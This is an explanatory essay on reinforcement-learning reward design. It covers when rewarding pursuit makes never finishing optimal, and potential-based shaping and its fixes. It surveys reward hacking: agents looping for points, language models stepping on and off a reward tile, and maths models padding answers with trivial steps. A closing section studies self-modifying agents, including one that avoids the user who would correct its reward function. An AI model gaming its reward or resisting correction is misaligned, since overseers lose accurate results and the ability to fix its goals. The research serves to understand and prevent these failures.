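How much pursuit can be rewarded depends mostly on what happens after the agent finishes. If nothing follows, a pursuit reward one hundredth the size of the attainment reward can make never finishing the best policy. If a new goal follows at once, the pursuit reward can come close to the attainment reward and finishing will still be the best policy, though the agent will have little reason to prefer it. The calculations below assume an ideal agent that knows its options and picks the one with the largest discounted reward.

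### One goal and then nothing

Suppose each step of pursuit pays $p$, whether or not it brings the agent closer, and attainment pays $A$ once, after which the agent receives nothing. An agent that could finish now but first spends $n$ more steps on pursuit gets

$$p\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n A = \frac{p}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(A - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term on the right, $p/(1-\gamma)$, is the worth of pursuing forever. If $A$ is larger than that, the bracket is positive and every delay shrinks it, so the agent should finish at once. If $A$ is smaller, every delay helps, and the agent should never finish. Never finishing therefore wins once

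$$p > (1-\gamma)A$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$, the threshold is 0.01. At $p = 0.9$, endless pursuit is worth 90 and finishing is worth 1. The walker from the first section, with a pursuit reward of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, should also never eat, because endless pursuit is worth 8 and eating is worth 1.

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) turn the same inequality into a design rule in *Tiered Reward*. The reward for an ordinary state, divided by $1-\gamma$, must be lower than the reward for the goal and higher than the reward for an obstacle such as lava. They prove that the best policy under this rule is never dominated, meaning no other policy matches it at both reaching goals early and putting off obstacles while beating it at one of them. Ranking the goal above ordinary states and ordinary states above lava is not enough. Of 1,000 random reward functions with that ranking,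 90.5% produced a dominated policy.

The threshold for pursuit reward is lower for more patient agents, because they give more weight to the future reward they could collect by delaying. It is 0.1 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.001 for a discount factor of 0.999. With no discounting and no deadline, any positive pursuit reward is too much.

With a known deadline, the agent still puts off finishing as long as $p$ is above the threshold, but on the last possible step it takes $A$ if $A$ is larger than $p$. An unpredictable end works more like impatience. If there is a 10% chance at each step that the whole opportunity disappears, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.89, and the threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.11.

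The threshold limits the reward for each step, not the total, so a long pursuit can be as rewarding as its attainment. For example, a project that takes 100 steps at 0.01 each gives a total reward of about 1 along the way, as much as finishing it does.

The result also depends on attainment being rewarded only once. Gershman points out that if a goal is rewarding and the game doesn't end there, an agent that maximises value will stay at the goal. Finishing is then worth $A/(1-\gamma)$ and is better than continued pursuit whenever $A$ is greater than $p$. Satisfaction that fades makes a goal more like a single reward, which is the case where pursuit rewards do the most harm.

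### Paying only for progress

The obvious repair is to pay only for steps towards the goal. This hardly helps if stepping away costs nothing. An agent next to the goal can step back for 0, step forward for $p$, and repeat. Looping forever is worth $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$, which beats finishing when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}A$$

For a discount factor of 0.99 and an attainment reward of 1, this threshold is about 0.02, double the earlier one because only every second step is rewarded.

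*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) derives this threshold for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. A common method rewards each step according to how closely it resembles the expert's, which unintentionally rewards pursuit. In the paper's three-state example, the method gives about 0.3 for the approach and 0.477 for the final step, making the approach reward about thirty times too large. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) examines the case where every expert step, including the last, gives the same reward. Looping then earns more than finishing for any discount factor above about 0.618, and the discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher. The best-known example of such a loop is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

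### A new goal every time

Now suppose a new goal appears as soon as the agent attains the old one. The arithmetic for this case doesn't come from a published source, but it needs only the discounted sum. Each goal takes nine steps of pursuit and a tenth step that attains it. An agent that dawdles forever gets $p$ at every step. An agent that keeps finishing gets the same, except that every tenth step pays $A$ instead of $p$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its advantage from the start of a pursuit is

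$$\frac{\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}(A-p) \approx 9.55\,(A-p)$$

With $A = 1$, finishing earns 9.55 more than dawdling when the pursuit reward is 0, and 0.955 more when it is 0.9. In the second case, the totals are about 91 for finishing and 90 for dawdling. Finishing still earns more for any $p$ below $A$, and here the agent also receives at least 0.9 at every step. This is presumably what someone who wants to make pursuit more rewarding hopes for.

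This result is fragile, though. Suppose the last step takes extra effort, which subtracts $e$ from the agent's reward. The advantage of finishing becomes $9.55\,(A-p-e)$, so at $p = 0.9$ dawdling is better if $e$ exceeds 0.1. Without the pursuit reward, $e$ would have to exceed 1. A writer who loves drafting but dreads showing the manuscript to anyone is in roughly this position.

Doubt about success has a similar effect. If the final attempt succeeds with probability $q$, a failed attempt earns no reward, and a new goal follows either way, then trying is worthwhile only if $qA > p$. With $A = 1$, the agent should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90% when $p = 0.9$, or above 10% when $p = 0.1$.

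The designer could restore the reward gap by multiplying both rewards by ten. The reward is then 9 for pursuit and 10 for attainment, so pursuit is still 90% as rewarding, but the gap is back to 1 and the agent will put up with as much effort as before. This works only if the reward signal can go that high. It wouldn't work for Rayo and Becker's forager, whose happiness has a fixed maximum. Multiplying also doesn't help when success is uncertain or when there is only one goal, because the thresholds in those cases depend only on the ratio of the two rewards.

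Most real goals lie somewhere between the two cases: a new pursuit begins, but not immediately. Suppose $k$ idle steps, which pay nothing, follow each attainment. By the same arithmetic, finishing wins only if

$$p < \frac{A}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^k}$$

With no idle steps, $p$ must be below $A$. With infinitely many, the limit is the one-goal threshold, $(1-\gamma)A$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$, the limit on the pursuit reward falls from 1 to about 0.50 with one idle step, 0.096 with ten and 0.016 with a hundred. At $p = 0.9$, a single idle step makes the agent stop finishing. Anyone who makes pursuit this rewarding therefore also has to make sure that the next pursuit is ready.

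### Paying part of the reward in advance

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by giving some of the attainment reward early and taking it back if the agent retreats. It adds the change in score, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to the reward for each step.

Suppose a walker needs three steps to approach a goal and a fourth to reach it, with no discounting. The starting square scores 0, the next three squares score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the goal scores 0. Adding the change in score to each step's reward gives 0.3 for each approach step and $1 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for the last. The approach earns 0.9 in total, and each of its steps earns three times as much as arriving. But any route that reaches the goal still earns 1 in total, as it did without the scores.

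Waiting earns nothing, because a walker that stays on the square worth 0.9 gets $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. The rewards around any loop also add up to zero, since the walker ends on the square where it began.

With discounting, the extra rewards along a route of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The score of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is a *telescoping sum*, the same cancellation that simplified Gershman's expected prediction error. The score at the start remains, but no action can change it. The score at the end is zero if the agent reaches the goal. If the task never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term towards zero.

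Ng and colleagues prove the result one decision at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits a value into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = E\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

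$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that receives the extra reward and whose optimal values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The extra reward subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action stays the same. The values of any other policy shift by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

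In the undiscounted example, a walker that stops for good one square short of the goal keeps its 0.9, so finishing adds only 0.1. If that square had scored 1.2, stopping there would have beaten finishing. Ng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, without discounting, every policy eventually reaches the end. Discounting penalizes waiting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each step spent on the square worth 0.9 gives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.009$. If the walker never moves on, the discounted sum of these penalties is −0.9, so it gradually loses the whole 0.9 it had gained.

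When a task can end in several ways, every final state needs a score of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each transition subtracts the score that the previous one added, and no transition follows the last state to subtract its score. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a nonzero final score can lead the agent to the wrong ending. In its example, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a score of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a score of 10. The agent compares $1000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$ and picks the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. The rule also applies to failures and time limits, so an agent that gives up loses the shaping reward it has collected.

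The scores don't have to be accurate, which matters for tasks like writing a novel, where nobody can measure progress exactly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this, since its scores come from a model that interprets images and text and may be wrong. The scores can even change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that each step must then use the old state's score at the time the agent left it and the new state's score at the time the agent reached it. Otherwise the terms no longer cancel.

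If satisfaction is reward, shaping gives the walker more of it early and less on arrival, but the total is the same. If satisfaction is value, shaping leaves the walker less satisfied along the way. Its value on the four squares before the goal drops from 1 on each to 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, because value counts only the reward still to come and the walker has already received some of it. Potential-based shaping preserves the incentive to finish by spreading reward along the route, and when the score at the start is 0, it adds no reward overall.

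One way to add reward for pursuit is to reward each milestone only once. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) studies subgoals that an agent can visit only once per attempt, and shows that under certain conditions rewarding them reduces the computation needed to find a policy that reaches the goal. Once an agent has collected these rewards, it can't get more by delaying. It may still take a detour to collect one, so the guarantee is weaker than for potential-based shaping.

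### Raising the baseline

In an unending task, a baseline shift is safer than a pursuit reward. It leaves the reward gap unchanged and raises the value of every action equally, as *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives from the Bellman equation. In the repeated-goal example, a shift of 0.9 raises the reward for each step of pursuit to 0.9 but leaves the advantage of finishing at 9.55. A pursuit reward of the same size cuts that advantage by nine tenths.

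If the task ends at the goal, the extra reward $c$ ends too. Finishing now is worth $A + c$ and never finishing is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so never finishing is worth more once $c > (1-\gamma)A/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$, that threshold is 0.0101, practically the same as for a pursuit reward. At $c = 0.9$, finishing now is worth 1.9 and never finishing is worth 90.

Shifting rewards downward makes the agent hurry to end the episode, which is useful if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. If there are other ways, the agent may take the quickest, a problem that Jena and colleagues call termination bias. One of the reward functions that Zhou and colleagues tested gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal. It ranks the squares sensibly but penalises stepping on an ordinary square almost as heavily as stepping into lava, and the resulting policy is poor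 at avoiding lava.

A designer can also shift the baseline without meaning to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses programs that infer a reward function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. In the method it analyses, adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the choices. But when tasks vary in length, that arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

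Counting the reward that follows the end of the task fixes this. Kostrikov and colleagues add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the task ends and never leaves, and give it its own reward. If a shift of 0.9 continues there forever, reaching the goal is worth $1 + 90 = 91$ and dawdling is worth 90, so finishing is again worth 1 more. The designer could instead give the whole 91 on arrival, which is potential-based shaping with a score of −90 on every square before the goal. A one-goal task can therefore reward pursuit with 0.9 per step, but only if it rewards attainment about a hundred times as much, which is far from making the two equally rewarding.

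The table below compares the redesigns for $\gamma = 0.99$ and an original attainment reward of 1. The agent starts one step from the goal in the one-goal columns and at the beginning of a ten-step pursuit in the last column.

| Redesign | One goal: finish now | One goal: never finish | New goals: advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 9.55 |
| Pursuit reward of 0.9 | 1 | 90 | 0.955 |
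| Baseline shift of 0.9 | 1.9 | 90 | 9.55 |
| Potential-based shaping, score of 0.9 next to the goal | 0.1 | −0.9 | 9.55 |

### Agents that have to learn

These results describe the best policy, but a real agent still has to find it, and the differences it must detect can be tiny. In the repeated-goal case with $p = 0.9$, delaying attainment by one step reduces the agent's total reward of 91 by about 0.01, or one part in 8,700. With no pursuit reward, the same delay lowers the total by 1%. An agent with slightly noisy estimates could easily miss the first difference, much as Rayo and Becker's forager can't distinguish plans that feel almost equally good.

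Baseline shifts that are harmless in theory can also ruin learning. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in tasks that never end, and almost every combination of task and algorithm failed catastrophically. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that standard methods do much worse after a constant shift, but that the shift no longer affects them if the average reward is subtracted. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), an upward shift makes a learner stick to what it knows instead of exploring, as the contented maze agent did.

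*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect on a simple learner's updates as starting its value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of 0. Good scores therefore give the learner a head start and bad ones mislead it, even though neither changes the best policy. The earlier equivalence between a fixed aspiration level and optimistic starting estimates is the special case where every state has the same score.

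The relative size of the rewards also matters. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) placed 19 subgoals along a chain of states. An agent that received the same reward at each subgoal learned more slowly than either one whose rewards rose towards the goal or one that received no subgoal rewards. A flat pursuit reward is the simplest way to make the whole pursuit rewarding, but it may slow learning even where it leaves the best policy unchanged.

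In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested potential-based shaping on agents that could see only a small area around them. In one task, the agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava. Scores based on walking distance to the goal sped up learning, but scores based on straight-line distance didn't. With the wider of two fields of view, the straight-line scores also raised the share of early training attempts that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. The scores were negative everywhere except at an ending, where they had to be 0, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate reward. Halfway along the route, that reward was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total extra reward over a whole attempt, so lava is never the better choice, but an agent early in training hasn't learned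 that.

In an easier maze without lava, three of ten runs with walking-distance scores and a narrow view never learned to reach the goal, although all ten unshaped runs did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small reward for standing still, which arises because negative scores turn the usual penalty for waiting into a bonus. In the failed runs, wandering until time ran out collected more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal (about 2.5 to 2.8 against 2.1). They raised all the scores to restore the penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

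## What have artificial agents done when rewarded for progress or exploration?

Some agents rewarded for progress or exploration have gone in circles, while others have reached goals they never reached without those rewards. In most of the failures, the agent could collect a reward repeatedly without getting closer to finishing. None of these agents could alter the code that computed its reward, so the failures are reward farming, not wireheading.

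### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap earned the program a reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress.

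Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show the same loop on a row of squares. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains an extra 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward and a step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$. Subtracting 3 for each step in the wrong direction makes the extra reward potential-based, so the agent no longer gains by pacing back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that weren't potential-based.

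OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar problem. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. People mostly try to finish the race, presumably because they care about more than points.

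DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI proposed three fixes: having the agent copy human players, having people rate its attempts, and training it on many similar games so that it could infer the goal of a race. OpenAI didn't report testing any of them on the boat.

### Language models on the same course

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in a text version of a simplified boat race. Arrow tiles on a small circuit give a reward when the boat crosses them in the right direction. A second score, hidden from the model, tracks real progress around the circuit. Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both measures. After training on the observed reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped on and off a single arrow, earning an observed reward of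 about 22 and a hidden score close to 0.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden score was 48 and its observed reward was 24, so laps earned about as much observed reward as looping. The failure therefore differs from the one in CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing. Looping had no advantage over laps for the smaller models, but they discovered it first. Their training method compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones, so it can't reinforce a full lap if none of the attempts includes one.

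Çağatan and Zhao tried to get the models to explore more. A small bonus for varied output made no difference on the boat race, and a bonus ten times larger produced incoherent text. They also tried rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to question the obvious move, and showing them more of their own history. None of these worked either, but they report those results for other tasks, so one might still help with the boat race.

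Models can also loop without any training on the reward. GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth after 36 steps and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But the prompt described neither the goal nor the reward, so this is weak evidence that the model was pursuing reward. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Unclear instructions are probably part of the problem, but Çağatan and Zhao argue that they aren't the main part, since the best model inferred the task by itself.

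Another task produced the opposite failure. The agent had to cross an island to a goal, losing 1 point per step, and stepping into the water ended the attempt. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering. In one of the 14-billion-parameter runs, the model did learn to reach the goal.

### A maze with a television

Exploration rewards don't require the designer to know where the goal is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for encountering things they couldn't predict:

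$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of what it sees next. The probability $p$ comes from a model that the agent trains while it explores. A new corridor is hard to predict, so it gives a large reward. Once the agent has learned what the corridor looks like, $p$ is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0, which gives the agent a reason to leave familiar places.

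The researchers tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while those that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Suppose there are eight equally likely channels. Even a perfect model can give each only a probability of 1/8, so every switch gives a reward of $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, however long the agent has been watching. (The experiments used squared prediction error instead, but random channels keep that high too.) The television slowed learning drastically, but when the experiment ran for long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers don't report how many. The television therefore sometimes caused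 only a long delay, although the result is often used to illustrate how curiosity can trap an agent.

One fix is to reward a *fall* in prediction error, so that the agent earns nothing from noise it can never learn to predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Another is to count how often the agent has visited each state and reward it for reaching rarely visited ones. This reliably avoids the problem in small grid worlds, but isn't feasible in many environments with very many states.

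### What exploration bonuses do to finishing

*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three exploration bonuses in five grid tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. The first, based on visit counts, gave agents $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state they had seen $N$ times, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The second was a curiosity bonus based on prediction error. The third, an entropy bonus, rewarded agents for choosing actions unpredictably.

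The hardest task was to find a key in a large grid, unlock a door and reach the goal behind it. Agents with the visit-count bonus learned to do this in four of ten runs, while agents with the curiosity or entropy bonus, or with no bonus, never did. In a task that required opening a red door and then a blue one, agents without a bonus succeeded in eight of ten runs, and agents with the visit-count or curiosity bonus succeeded in all ten. Agents with the entropy bonus did worse than those without a bonus. They learned to go to the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one, perhaps because opening it had such unpredictable results.

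Nearly every version of the exploration bonuses lowered the average reward in a task with four connected rooms, where the agent and the goal started in random places. Agents without a bonus already found the goal fairly often, and agents with curiosity or entropy bonuses spent too long searching rooms they were already in. Of the three types, bonuses based on visit counts lowered the reward least.

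An advantage of visit-count bonuses is that they eventually become too small to compete with the goal. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99 and a goal reward of at most about 1, the one-goal threshold is again about 0.01 per step. In the large key-and-door task, they multiplied the bonus by 0.01, so only the first visit to a state reaches that threshold. In the four rooms, they multiplied it by 1, so the agent has to visit a state 10,000 times before the bonus falls that low.

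Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tried a correction called generalized reward matching, which guarantees that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. When the bonus was based on visit counts, the correction raised the number of successful runs from four to six in the large key-and-door task, but lowered it from ten to seven in the two-door task. As with potential-based shaping, the guarantee doesn't ensure that an agent will learn the best policy, and training was fairly short. It lasted about 2 million steps when calculated from the paper's settings, though the paper variously gives 2, 10 and 20 million.

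### Scoring each step of an answer

Language models solve maths problems by writing out a series of steps. The simplest way to train them is with a *success reward*, which they receive only if the final answer is right. A *process reward* also scores each step, usually with a second model trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. A process reward is a pursuit reward, because the model can earn it before solving the problem and even if it never does.

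Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a model for both correct answers and individual reasoning steps. A correct answer earned 5 and each step earned up to 1, so six almost perfect steps earned more than a correct answer. The model learned to pad its answers with steps that were easy to get right. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each, and it collected a total reward of 146. Later in training, some of its steps were a single word or an emoji.

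The researchers tested two repairs. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a bad one loses something, so padding can't increase the total. *Differencing* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score:

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the success reward. Suppose an answer has four steps and the first three score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Adding more steps doesn't change this total. The rewards for the second and third steps add up to 0.8, the second step's score, so training can still favour a good second step over a bad one.

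The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model did on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, when it gave its most likely answer.

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Success reward only | 30.6% |
| Success reward and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Success reward and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Success reward and differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Success reward and scores with both repairs | 31.4% |

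The result for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got much worse after that. The repairs prevented this decline, but the best of them beat the success reward alone by less than one percentage point. Still, in all but one comparison, the six models that Gao and colleagues trained with both repairs did better than models trained only on success.

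Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step scores is a mistake, and judge an answer by its weakest step instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, their sum is 1.3, and another easy step worth 0.9 would raise it to 2.2. The minimum would stay at −0.5. The method penalizes the steps up to and including the weakest one for the low score, and neither rewards nor penalizes later steps.

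When the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter maths model for the sum of its step scores, it learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Scoring each solution by its weakest step instead raised the average to 49.3 without checking final answers. Training on checked answers alone raised it to 48.3, but took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

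But 49.3 is the score of the best version saved during training. At training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". Cheng and colleagues blame the scoring model, which scores each step without taking into account that nothing follows it. The scoring rule probably contributes too. It removes the incentive to pad answers but creates one to stop early, because every extra step could lower the minimum score. When the model may fail to solve the problem, its safest output is a single harmless step.

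Checking the final answers to 10% of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of the improvement over step scores alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four was about 46 with the mixture and 45 with step scores alone. The mixture also scored two to three points higher on two other models, so it probably helps accuracy, but stability seems a better reason to use it.

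Checking answers wasn't a complete safeguard either. In one run with doubled process rewards, some long, repetitive answers happened to end correctly and received the success reward, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Which progress rewards help?

The largest gains come from tasks where an agent rewarded only at the goal almost never reaches it, such as the nine-room maze and the large key-and-door task. If the agent can already find the goal, a bonus helps less and may distract it. Burda and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to the ordinary score in five Atari games where points are rare. The average score rose in four of them, including from 1,783 to 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 5,020 to 3,036 in Private Eye. In Venture it rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416, which means that only one of the three runs scored. The researchers saw no large difference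 overall, and they hadn't tuned the size of the bonus.

It also matters whether an agent can keep collecting the reward without doing the task. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. This crude pursuit reward works because the agent can stay alive only by hitting the ball, and hitting the ball breaks bricks.

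Agents can also make progress when rewarded only for curiosity, measured as prediction error. Without any reward for points, curious agents scored higher than random ones in 70 to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. One got through several levels of Super Mario Bros. and, with more computing power, discovered 11. *Motif* (2023) instead based the reward on an AI model's feedback. An agent trained only on this reward in the dungeon game NetHack survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels than agents whose training included the game's score.

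Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers put new things along the route to winning. Where they don't, curiosity may not help, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random ones. In Pong, curious agents learned to keep the ball in play, but their scores levelled off while the games got longer. When both players were curious, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator. These agents weren't sacrificing a trained goal, since they had no reward for winning, but they came close to the agent that critics of pursuit rewards fear, one that plays well without trying to win.

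Common failures of reasoning models still include reasoning without solving the problem, overly short answers and meaningless repetition, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). But rewarding only the final result leaves the steps of a long task unconstrained, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), so agents can find shortcuts that pass the final check without doing the work properly.

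One compromise is to make the process reward depend on success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that rewards a model's reasoning only if the resulting program passes when executed. An agent can't collect this reward by pursuing the goal forever, because it gets nothing until it succeeds. But a model that almost never writes working code gets almost no reward for reasoning well, even though it most needs help along the way.

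## Would an agent choose to make its own reward easier to get?

An agent that could rewrite its own goals might adopt ones that are trivially easy to satisfy, or it might refuse to change them. Its choice depends mainly on whether it judges the change by its current goals or by the goals it would have afterwards. The change would be a great success by the new goals, but it would usually mean achieving less of what the agent currently wants.

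### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied ideal agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. Each agent has a *utility function*, $u$, which gives every possible history of the agent and its world a score between 0 and 1. (An ordinary reward learner is the special case where the score is the latest reward.) The agent picks the action with the highest expected discounted sum

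$$E\left[u(h_1) + \gamma u(h_2) + \gamma^2 u(h_3) + \dots\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to the $k$th step from now. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in the utility function they use here and in how they predict their own later actions.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes it will keep acting as it would now, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how it would act after the modification.

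Suppose a forager repeatedly spends nine steps looking for food and eats on the tenth. It gets a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for looking, and its discount factor is 0.99. If nothing changes, its discounted future reward is 9.55. Someone now offers to change it so that looking for food satisfies it as much as eating, and every step gives a reward of 1.

The hedonistic forager accepts. By the goals it would have after the change, its future is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which is the most that any future could be worth. Everitt and colleagues prove the general version: for a hedonistic agent, nothing beats adopting a utility function that gives the top score to everything. (Gershman's criterion, which rewards only what the agent hasn't yet learned to expect, was meant to remove most of this temptation.)

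The ignorant forager has no preference. It assumes it will keep eating every tenth step, so accepting and refusing are both worth 9.55. It might accept by accident, just as it might damage its own circuits by accident.

The realistic forager foresees that its changed self would have no reason to prefer eating to looking for food. By the forager's present goals, the future is worth 0 if that self never eats and about 4.54 if it eats half as often as before. The forager refuses the change in both cases. It is indifferent only if its changed self would happen to eat as often as before.

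| Agent | Goals it uses | Whose actions it predicts | Worth of refusing | Worth of accepting, if the changed forager never eats | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either self's | 9.55 | 100 | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present self's | 9.55 | 9.55 | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future self's | 9.55 | 0 | Resists correction |

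Everitt and colleagues also prove that every later version of a realistic agent will act as well, by the original goals, as the original would have. The proof takes one version at a time. The agent chooses its successor as part of choosing an action. If it chose a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise, it could have done better by staying as it was. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and that neither its utility function nor the world's response depends directly on the change itself.

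A realistic agent needn't refuse every redesign. It would be indifferent to a baseline shift in an unending task, because the shift doesn't change its behaviour. It might welcome a pursuit reward. The forager without a memory in the first section ate far more worms when its designers rewarded it mainly for doing new things. If it could have foreseen this, it would have had enough reason to accept the change, because it already wanted worms. Real agents might gain from a redesign in this way, unlike the perfect planners in the theorem.

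### An agent that won't be corrected

Keeping to present goals in this way is a problem when those goals are wrong. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the reward function corrected by visiting a user's square, or use two other squares to switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

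An ordinary reward maximiser switches both rewards to positive and collects everything, while a realistic agent avoids the user and the switches and keeps gathering rocks. A designer who decided halfway through training to reward pursuit more would face the same resistance if the agent expected the new reward to make it finish less often.

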